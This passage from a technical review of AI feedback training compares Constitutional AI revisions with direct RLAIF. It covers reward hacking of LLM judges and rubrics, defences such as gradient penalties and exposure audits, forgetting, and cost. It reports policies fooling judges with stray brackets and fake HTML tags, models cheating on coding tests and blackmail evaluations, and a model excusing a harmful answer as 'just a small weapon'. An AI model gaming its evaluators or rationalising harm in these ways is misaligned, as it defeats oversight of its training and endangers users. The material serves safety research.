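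Retraining the judge almost eliminated the problem. Another group had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers, which cut its average error on these strings to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of an answer and labelled as wrong. The average error fell to 0.1%, and the highest error for any combination of string and dataset fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The judge's agreement with human graders hardly changed. But the test used a fixed set of strings, and a policy in training can find new ones.

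Simpler defences were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason before deciding and taking a majority vote of five attempts helped on some datasets, but raised the smaller Qwen judge's error rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. Hiding the question from the judge worked very well for maths, but direct RLAIF can't use this defence because its judge usually has no correct answer to compare the response with.

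A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed that developers can predict which one a policy will exploit first. For each pattern, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct, they measured how often the untrained policy produced it, $p$, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, $f$. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step is

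$$E = 256\, p f.$$

If the policy produces a pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the policy initially receives about three undeserved rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues call this quantity exposure. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using seven judges. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predicting the pattern from the judge's error rate alone would have been correct in only 6 of those runs.

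In the main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of the answers to these, so an accepted trick scored well above its group's average and earned an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where the judges accepted almost two-thirds of answers, the same trick earned only 0.7 to 0.8. In two other runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, because the policy switched to another pattern.

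### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

A rubric breaks a judge's decision into smaller questions, which should leave less room for bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can still exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from *RubricHub*, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three frontier models all rejected.

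With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

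Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or were only on roughly the right topic.

Using the strong judge didn't correct the flaws in the rubrics. When the three frontier models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

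The rubrics' weights may explain this result. About 90% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and under 9% depended on whether the answer's claims were true or on what it left out. A policy could therefore score higher by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder form of the same imbalance, so some of the HealthBench gains in earlier rubric experiments may reflect longer answers rather than better ones. However, Li and colleagues' model also improved greatly on Arena-Hard, which doesn't use those rubrics.

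Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used language models as evaluators. They suggest giving more weight to penalties but haven't tested this.

They did find a way to detect when a weak judge has stopped being useful. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then measure how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. For an answer of $T$ tokens under rubric $C$, the difference per token is

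$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\big].$$

This value is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Its average over many answers correlated with the frontier models' scores at between 0.91 and 0.97, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. The weak judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no sign of when to stop.

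### Restraining the policy

Developers can also leave the judge alone and change how the policy learns. The usual restraint is the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared it with a penalty on the size of the gradient. With $J$ as the average reward, their method maximises

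$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The gradient penalty is based on the idea that a hacked reward often sits on a narrow peak, where a tiny change in the text causes a large change in the score. For example, an extra bracket can turn a wrong answer into a high-scoring one without changing its true quality. A large gradient is a sign of such a peak, so the penalty steers the policy towards regions where the score changes more gradually. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and computes the gradient again.

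Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained other policies on an exact check of the answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems each policy actually solved.

| Policy and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
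| 0.5B policy, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.5B policy, exact check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B policy, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 1.5B policy, exact check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, and the smaller one learned to write excess brackets and made-up HTML tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, and the gradient penalty worked even better. But even the best policy trained on the judge's scores solved fewer problems than the same policy trained with an exact check and no penalty. When the reward was reliable, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

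The gradient penalty steers the policy away from narrow peaks but, as the researchers acknowledge, not from a broad range of answers that the judge overrates. A steady preference for length or reassurance might be this kind of bias. The theoretical argument also assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete. These results come from small models, and only the 0.5-billion-parameter runs used several random seeds.

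### Faults that revisions pass on

Revisions can introduce errors too. In Bai and colleagues' work, the model's critiques were often inaccurate, but SL-CAI was not trained on them, so a bad critique did harm only if the model followed it when revising. That happened in the shoplifting example, where the last revision dropped the point that theft is illegal.

With enough data, SFT teaches the policy to produce a fault about as often as the training data contains it. Filtering can lower that share. Suppose 20% of revisions are faulty, and a filter removes 80% of those and 10% of the good ones. The faulty share of what remains is

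$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 5\%.$$

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from tasks with clear outcomes, such as the agents' repairs in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*. Filtering constitutional revisions would usually require a judge, which would have the weaknesses already described.

*Constitution or Collapse?* shows several other failures in one small replication of Constitutional AI. The researcher first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, then had it revise its own answers to about 11,000 harmful prompts and fine-tuned it on most of the final revisions. A second stage used DPO on about 5,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-4o choosing the better one in each pair. Attacks on the final model succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 71% for the instruction-tuned model. But its average score for ordinary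 conversation fell 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score fell by a full point.

A likely cause of the lost helpfulness is that the supervised stage used only revised answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues had mixed in ordinary helpful answers to prevent this. The best evidence that mixing helps comes from Wen and colleagues' self-distillation experiment, where fine-tuning the teacher on both safe and ordinary answers made the student much more helpful.

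The replication also produced a model that sometimes couldn't end an answer. It wrote a polite closing line, wished the user a great day, and then repeated variations of both. The study traces this to the supervised stage, where many revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis. On this account, the model learned from those revisions to repeat itself at the end of an answer and extended the pattern to whole sentences.

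Repetition can grow far beyond its level in the training data because each repeat becomes part of the text the model continues. If the chance of another repeat is always $c$, the average run has $1/(1-c)$ items. Raising $c$ from 0.90 to 0.99 lengthens the average run from 10 items to 100, so a small error in learning when to stop can make runs much longer.

The paper calls this "model collapse", a term that usually refers to the decline of models repeatedly trained on generated text. Its conclusion that small models may be unable to improve themselves goes further than the evidence, which comes from a single model trained on one round of revisions. The researcher tested only the final model, so DPO may have caused or worsened the repetition. The overlong answers that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw after SFT on revisions may be a similar failure. GPT-4-turbo wrote those revisions, so this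 kind of failure may not require a weak reviser.

The proposed remedy is to have a stronger model clean the revisions before training, but the paper doesn't test it. Deleting strings of emojis would be easy, but it would be harder to catch subtler changes in style, such as the overconfidence that Kim and colleagues found in answers written with access to the solution. A filter for correctness would have kept those answers, because they were all correct.

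### Whether a policy can hack revisions

With a fixed dataset, revise-then-train largely rules out reward hacking because there is no reward to exploit. The reviser finishes its work before training begins and never sees the trained policy's answers. If the reviser overuses reassuring phrases, the policy will copy them, but it gets no feedback that would push it to use even more.

Filtering with a judge brings back some of the pressure, but only a limited amount. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the selected answers can differ from the original distribution by at most

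$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats of KL divergence. For the best of four, that is 0.64 nats, whereas the reward in Lee and colleagues' setup could justify a divergence of nearly 7. The limit applies to one round of selection, however, and repeated rounds can push the policy much further. He and colleagues' overlong summaries came from a policy that copied the best of four fresh answers, so even plain SFT can over-optimise.

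Repeated revision may also push answers toward the revising model's biases. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness scores kept rising after the first revision had removed most of the harm, so some of the later gains may have come from answers that only looked more harmless.

The greatest risk may come when a developer uses revisions first and reinforcement learning second. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained policy produced only 19 examples of the patterns that fooled the judges in about 175,000 answers. The policy exploited such patterns only in runs where the researchers had planted them in the SFT data. When two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of that data, the policy exploited one of them in all six runs.

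The researchers planted those patterns deliberately, but a reviser's habits could enter the data in the same way. A harmless habit in SL-CAI's answers could become a hack if the judge in the next stage rewards it. Lyu and colleagues' audit is a way to check for this before reinforcement learning begins. It requires about 4,000 answers from the fine-tuned model, roughly 5% of what one of their training runs generated, and a test of how often the judge accepts each suspicious pattern. It finds only patterns someone has thought to look for.

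## What each method teaches the model

A model may decline the wifi request because it has learned not to help people break into other people's networks, or because it has learned that questions about hacking get a certain kind of reply. On prompts like those in training, nobody could tell the two apart. The difference matters when the model gets a request its developers didn't foresee.

### Competing accounts

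On one account, revise-then-train teaches a model the wording of good answers, because SFT trains it to reproduce every token of a revision but not the critique behind it. On another account, it teaches the principles. Revised answers to thousands of different requests have little in common except the principles behind them, so those may be the easiest pattern to learn.

Direct RLAIF rewards the policy according to a judge model's scores. A score doesn't prescribe any wording, so the policy can learn to follow the principle without imitating a given response. But it may instead learn to produce responses that the judge scores too highly.

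Two unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish between these accounts. In one, a user has forgotten the password to their own router and asks how to get back in. In the other, a landlord asks an AI agent to forward a tenant's browsing history. This request doesn't mention hacking, but it violates the tenant's privacy.

| What the model learned | Forgotten router password | Tenant's browsing history |
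|---|---|---|
| The wording of good revisions | Declines, because the question resembles the wifi request | Complies, because nothing resembles the wifi request |
| The principle, by either method | Helps | Declines |
| What pleases the judge | Gives the kind of answer the judge tended to overrate | Declines only if the judge noticed such cases in training |

Reflect-Reasoning succeeded on principles held out of training, but the model had those principles in its prompt. The result shows that the model learned to apply a written rule, but not whether it would still follow a rule that had been removed from the prompt.

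### One model tested after each stage

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after each stage of training on a constitution with five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to favour America and to prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model rarely showed either preference, so these two rules made it easy to see what training had taught.

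The model first trained on synthetic documents describing an assistant that follows the rules. In the SFT stage, it trained on about 5,100 answers, 2,052 of them to questions where a rule applied. The original model wrote these answers and the reasoning before them with the constitution in its prompt, and other models filtered them. Nobody critiqued or revised the answers, so this stage is only a rough stand-in for revise-then-train. The GRPO stage is closer to direct RLAIF. A judge scored each answer 1 if it broke no rule and helped the user, and 0 otherwise.

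The most precise figures for each stage are for a control version of the model that the researchers trained without the rule against harm. The last row covers 313 harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

| Behaviour | Original model | After documents and SFT | After the judge stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a listed cheese | Rarely | 97.8% | 100% |
| Picks the American company | Rarely | 69.2% | 98.2% |
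| Gives a harmful answer | 8.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The judge stage made a fairly strong preference for American companies almost universal. But it also scored about 15,000 answers to questions about the constitution, more than seven times as many as the SFT data contained, so the extra data may explain some of the increase.

The last row is the most surprising, because this version never trained on the rule against harm yet ended at 0.3%, the same as the matching version that did. A developer who had tested only the full constitution would probably have credited that rule for the result. The other rules, or a general habit of checking requests against rules, may have been enough to produce it.

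With the full constitution, scores on GPQA and IFBench (an instruction-following test) fell after the document stage and recovered almost completely by the end of the judge stage. The constitution may have contributed little to this recovery, because the judge stage also included maths and coding problems in which the model was rewarded only for correct answers.

The pattern was different for honesty, which was measured with MASK, a test that pressures a model to state something it believes to be false. The rate of lying fell after the documents and SFT, then rose almost to its original level after the judge stage. It ended at 18.6% and 18.2% for the two versions with published figures. The judge checked answers for honesty, but perhaps few of the training questions put the model under that kind of pressure. If so, the reward did nothing to preserve what the model had learned earlier.

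The researchers also tested the models as AI agents in fictional scenarios, such as one where an outsider asks for a company's confidential documents. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of samples. Three versions trained on the same rules, each with different reasons for following them, did so in 3.7%, 6.5% and 9.6%. In one case, the system prompt told the model to serve Chinese interests, and a trained model forwarded trade secrets that the original had refused to send.

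The rule against gaming evaluations also carried over unevenly. The trained models cheated less than the original model on short written tasks with an exploitable grading scheme, but they cheated about as often as it did when repairing real software whose tests contradicted the task. Overall, the training worked best on prompts similar to the training prompts. This would fit the models having learned surface features, but they may also have learned the principle and failed to recognise that it applied to unfamiliar tasks.

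These results come from one small model, and each version was trained once. Because each stage built on the one before, the results don't show what the judge stage by itself would have taught the model.

### Training that rewarded breaking the rules

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, a helpfulness judge rewarded full answers to harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitution. After 120 steps, the rate was 92% for the original model and 85% to 91% for the others.

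The rule against harm didn't cause even this delay. After 60 steps, the version trained without it reached 58.7%, and the versions trained with it reached 55.0% to 64.3%. When a constitution judge scored the other prompts during this training, the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps.

The models could still recall their rules after 120 steps, but before 92% of their harmful answers they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". A model's ability to recite a constitution is therefore poor evidence that it will follow one.

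A second experiment rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. This training raised the original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming problems from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. But on the short written tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

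The preference for the listed cheeses also lasted better than the preference for American companies. After further reinforcement learning with no reward for bad behaviour, the models still chose the listed cheeses at least 90% of the time, but in one case chose American companies only 18.8% of the time. Ordinary training on bug fixes reduced the preference for American companies to 59.5% in one model and 77.0% in another. A list of twelve cheeses may be easier to retain than a broad attitude that affects many kinds of answer, and favouring one country may also conflict with the original model's tendency to stay neutral. If broad attitudes are more fragile, later training may weaken much of what a constitution teaches, since constitutions consist mostly of broad attitudes.

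Kutasov and colleagues found that earlier training had a more lasting effect in a small, Haiku-class Claude model. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on good example answers made the model behave better, and this advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't work against the earlier training.

### Whether explaining the rules helps

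Kutasov and colleagues argue that a model must learn why an action is right. They found that example answers that merely avoided harmful actions helped much less than answers that also discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on 3 million tokens from their dataset of ethical advice reduced harmful actions as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios built like the test. This is their best evidence that teaching the reasons teaches the model something general. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

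Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the risk of training on scenarios close to the test. After Anthropic trained it this way, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

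None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reasons. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may improve its advice as well as its explanation, and advice about dilemmas differs from the test-like scenarios in many ways. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which suggests they hadn't merely memorised it. Yet the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

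*It's Just a Small Weapon* tested the effect of giving reasons in a more controlled way and found little difference. One constitution gave its five rules without reasons. Another required the model to follow them because they were its assigned rules. The third based the other rules on loyalty to America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. After the training that rewarded harmful answers, all three models were about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often.

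The two findings can both be true because the experiments varied different things. Kutasov and colleagues compared answers with more and less ethical reasoning, whereas all three versions of gpt-oss-20b were trained on reasoning that consulted the rules, and only the justification for those rules differed. National advantage is an odd reason for refusing to help someone hurt people. A reason that explained what harm is and why it matters might help more with new cases. The version with the American justification had the lowest rate of harmful actions as an agent, at 3.7%, but this is weak evidence because each version was trained only once.

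When asked about their choices, the models with an assigned or American justification gave the reason they had trained on. But the judge had rewarded them for giving that reason, so their explanations don't show what drove the choices.

### Memorising and generalising

Much of the debate about what SFT and reinforcement learning teach draws on tasks with checkable answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained on compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computation.

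| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse under every changed rule, and reinforcement learning made it better. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means the model kept giving compass directions, which would be a clear case of learning the form of an answer. But reinforcement learning needed some SFT first. It failed completely on the base model, which couldn't follow the required format, and it couldn't restore a model that had already had too much SFT.

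Later work attributes much of SFT's failure to its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) blames using the same instruction throughout training, which lets a model ignore the instruction. Varying the instruction fixed this problem, and adding worked reasoning helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning. For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning.

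In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but SFT on about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning had generated, did about as well. About 98,000 of those answers were wrong, and including them helped, perhaps because they contained useful steps.

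The best SFT mixture outperformed reinforcement learning, but 90% of its answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. SFT can evidently transfer what a model learns through reinforcement learning, but this result does not show that SFT could have achieved the same gains without it. Training on answers from this closely related model also worked better than training on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. This suggests that a developer should prefer revisions in the policy's own style to revisions from a more capable model with an unfamiliar style.

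Answer format may also explain some of the measured gap. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score much higher than that, so this model was probably giving answers in a format that couldn't be scored.

Bai and colleagues' revisions answered many different prompts, which avoided one of these weaknesses, but without the critiques they lacked the explicit reasoning that helped in the other studies. Variety also matters for reinforcement learning. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training, the model improved faster on their tests of agents.

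### What training makes a model forget

Both methods can also damage what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed when reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but fell substantially when SFT improved it by the same amount.

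Forgetting depended mainly on how far the policy moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, this measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. With language models, it explained 71%.

Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it reweights answers that the policy already gives. Suppose answers either pass or fail, and the starting policy $\pi_0$ passes with probability $p$. The closest policy that always passes keeps the passing answers in their old proportions:

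$$\pi^\dagger(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{p} \ \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_0\big) = \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

Suppose a policy declines the wifi request 30% of the time, 27% in its usual style and 3% in a style the reviser prefers. A policy that always declines, in the same mixture of styles, has a KL divergence from the original of $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2 nats. A policy that always declines in the reviser's style has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.03)$, or 3.5 nats. The second policy is almost three times as far from the original but no safer than the first.

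Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the source of the training answers explained the difference in forgetting. Fine-tuning on correct answers newly sampled from the policy itself behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from contrasts between other models' answers behaved like SFT. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to keep the policy close to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

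*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its tests of forgetting included two sets of safety prompts. SFT still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when the model trained on correct answers it had written before training began. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting. Training a model on one set of its own revisions may therefore not be enough to prevent forgetting, but new revisions for each epoch might help.

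SL-CAI was at less risk of losing earlier training because it started from a pretrained model and also trained on ordinary helpful answers. The risk is greater for a current model that already has extensive training in how to behave. Reinforcement learning does not always preserve such training either, as gpt-oss-20b's loss of its preference for America shows. Most tests in these two studies measured knowledge and skills, which may survive further training better than a trained character does.

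### When the reward is a judge's opinion

The results on forgetting should apply to direct RLAIF at first, because they depend more on where the answers come from than on who scores them. But a pass-or-fail check stops changing the policy once every answer in a group passes. A judge that gives finer scores will nearly always score one answer above another, so training can keep changing the policy long after the answers are good enough. The argument that reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution assumes only two possible rewards.

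The preference for nearby solutions can also work against the principle. Suppose that before training, 2% of a policy's answers handle a difficult request well, and another 20% handle it badly but include a caring phrase. An accurate judge would pass only the good answers. If the phrase causes the judge to pass the bad answers too, and it rejects everything else, the nearest policy that always passes keeps the two kinds in the ratio of 1 to 10, so about 91% of its answers are bad.

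Generalisation has the same weakness. In Chu and colleagues' tasks, the reward exactly matched the rule the model was supposed to learn, so applying that rule more widely was an improvement. A policy trained on a judge's scores may apply the judge's biases just as widely. When Kutasov and colleagues selected SFT examples for their test-like scenarios, using a reward model gave worse results than using a prompted judge. They attribute this to the reward model being poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

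SFT on revisions has a similar problem, since a reviser can misapply a principle as easily as a judge can. So the findings on checkable tasks are better evidence of how much each method disturbs a model than of which one teaches principles.

### How to tell a principle from a surface feature

A useful experiment would separate the principle from the features that usually accompany it. For a privacy principle, researchers could write four sets of test prompts, with and without talk of hacking, and with and without a real violation. The router question would belong in the set with talk of hacking but no violation, and the landlord's request in the set with a violation but no talk of hacking.

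Let $a_{cv}$ be the share of prompts that the model declines, where $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains the surface cue and $v$ is 1 if it involves a violation. The effects of the principle and of the cue are then

$$E_{\text{principle}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11} - a_{10}) + (a_{01} - a_{00})\big], \qquad E_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{11} - a_{01}) + (a_{10} - a_{00})\big].$$

Consider two invented models that both decline 95% of real hacking requests and 5% of requests with neither feature. The first declines 80% of the router questions and 20% of the landlord's requests, so the principle raises its refusal rate by 15 percentage points and the cue raises it by 75. The second declines 15% and 85%, so the principle adds 80 points and the cue adds 10. The two models would look equally safe on a test made up only of real hacking requests.

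These prompts would be most useful in a direct comparison of the two methods, which nobody appears to have run. The comparison should use the same number of training answers for both methods and include a control for each, trained without the privacy principle, because gpt-oss-20b became less harmful even without a rule against harm. People, or at least a different judge, should grade the answers.

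Researchers could also give the judge and the reviser the same harmless bias, such as a preference for a particular phrase, and then compare how often the two trained models use that phrase on prompts unlike those used in training. A larger increase after one method would show that it spreads such biases more widely.

Another test is to change a fact the principle depends on. Under the constitution based on loyalty to America, the model dislikes Stilton because it is foreign, so it should like Stilton more if production moved to Wisconsin. The move should make no difference under the constitution that only assigns the list. The published preference test asked only about the cheeses as they are, but a user could mention the move before asking the model to choose.

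## What each method costs

Direct RLAIF requires a new answer and a new score for every update, but a score can be as short as one token. In revise-then-train, the critic and reviser generate much more text, but only once. With an 8-billion-parameter model in every role, either published run would cost under $1,000 in compute at late-2026 prices. The length of the judge's output, the number of reruns and the hours of human work therefore affect the total cost more than the choice of method does.

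### Why counting calls misleads

For direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues made eight passes through about 117,000 Reddit posts. That took roughly 935,000 judge calls if the policy wrote one summary per post on each pass. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts. That took 731,324 critiques and as many revisions, or about 1.46 million calls.

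A one-token score and a written critique count equally in these totals. In Bai and colleagues' shoplifting example, a critique averages 52 words and a revision 46, so one round generates about 130 tokens. Current assistants write longer answers, and a round on one of those generates several hundred. But a one-token score also requires the policy to write an answer and the judge to read both the prompt and that answer.

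Scoring can take much longer when the judge's output is longer. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored 200 answers to school maths problems in several ways on one GPU. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, a method that needs one output token took 49 seconds, and ratings on a Likert scale took 360 seconds. With Llama-3.1-8B, the times were 53 and 1,098 seconds.

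### The published runs at current prices

Let $a$, $b$ and $t$ be the prices of reading, writing and training on one token. The prompt has $P$ tokens, the answer $L$, the critique $C$, each set of instructions $I$ and the judge's output $o$. One scored answer in direct RLAIF then costs

$$\underbrace{aP + bL}_{\text{answer}} + \underbrace{a(P+L+I) + bo}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{t(P+L)}_{\text{update}}.$$

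For revise-then-train with $k$ rounds, one prompt costs

$$\underbrace{aP + bL}_{\text{first answer}} + k\,\big[\underbrace{a(P+L+I) + bC}_{\text{critique}} + \underbrace{a(P+L+C+2I) + bL}_{\text{revision}} + \underbrace{t(P+L)}_{\text{SFT}}\big].$$

These estimates assume 300 tokens for each prompt and each answer, 200 for each critique and 100 for each instruction. In November 2026, *Models & Pricing*, the price list for Thinking Machines' open-model training service, listed Qwen3-8B at $0.195 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written and $0.44 per million trained on. If Qwen3-8B is used in every role, a scored answer costs about $0.00064 and a prompt with four rounds of revision costs about $0.0038. The table applies these figures to the two published runs, including Bai and colleagues' 270,592 ordinary answers.

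| Part | Direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues' scale | Revise-then-train, Bai and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers, or first and ordinary answers | $223 | $108 |
| Scores | $128 | – |
| Critiques | – | $188 |
| Revisions | – | $274 |
| Training | $247 | $265 |
| Total (before rounding) | $598 | $834 |

The judge accounts for only about a fifth of the estimated cost of direct RLAIF. The estimate leaves out the second network that Lee and colleagues trained as a baseline. It also leaves out running the starting model on each answer to compute the KL penalty, which would add at least $109.

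Neither figure is what the original researchers paid, since they used other models and shorter texts. Lee and colleagues' summaries averaged about 40 tokens, so their run would cost roughly $300 at these prices. With a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters), in every role, the cost would rise to about $31,000 for direct RLAIF and about $40,000 for revise-then-train.

Revise-then-train would cost $343 instead of $834 with one revision round rather than four, and $286 if the critique were also left out. Bai and colleagues' findings suggest that these cuts would do little harm, though the later rounds may be worth paying for if the developer wants varied answers for a reinforcement learning stage.

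### What changes the order

A judge that reasons before scoring loses the advantage of the one-token score. In the next table, Qwen3-8B is still the policy, but the model that judges or revises varies. Prices for the Claude models come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The middle column assumes the judge writes 1,000 tokens for each answer.

| Judge, or critic and reviser | Direct RLAIF, score only | Direct RLAIF, judge reasons first | Revise-then-train, four rounds |
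|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $598 | $1,160 | $834 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $536 | $1,000 | $526 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3,110 | $21,800 | $6,520 |

With Opus 5.5, direct RLAIF costs about half as much as revise-then-train if the judge gives only a score, and more than three times as much if it reasons first. The revision figures for the Claude models include Anthropic's 50% discount for batches that don't need an immediate reply. A developer can get this discount on revisions by sending eight batches in sequence, one for each critique and revision step. In direct RLAIF, each policy update requires scores from the judge, so waiting for batches would slow training badly.

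Noisy scores can raise the cost further, because averaging out the noise requires grading each answer several times. Ye and Benton averaged three to six gradings of each answer in their experiments with prompted weak judges. Grading each answer six times with the reasoning Qwen3-8B judge would raise the judge's share of the cost from $689 to about $4,130.

A long constitution also adds to the cost of every call. If Opus 5.5 had to read a 5,000-token constitution before each of 935,000 scores, the constitution alone would cost $18,700. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price for text that the model has recently read and stored, which would bring this down to about $940.

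The number of answers per prompt affects the cost as much as the judge does. At the Qwen3-8B prices, two scored answers cost slightly more than one full round of revision, and six cost about the same as four rounds. GRPO often samples more than six. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used 60 steps with up to 58 prompts each and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of up to about 55,700 answers, compared with 5,104 in its SFT stage. More than half of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage were maths and coding problems, which didn't need a judge, but the policy still had to generate all the answers.

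Published training times show similar effects. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training with a 117-billion-parameter judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of which only ran the judge. Standard GRPO without the judge took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. Training with the judge therefore took 33% more time, as the paper reports, and 66% more GPU-hours.

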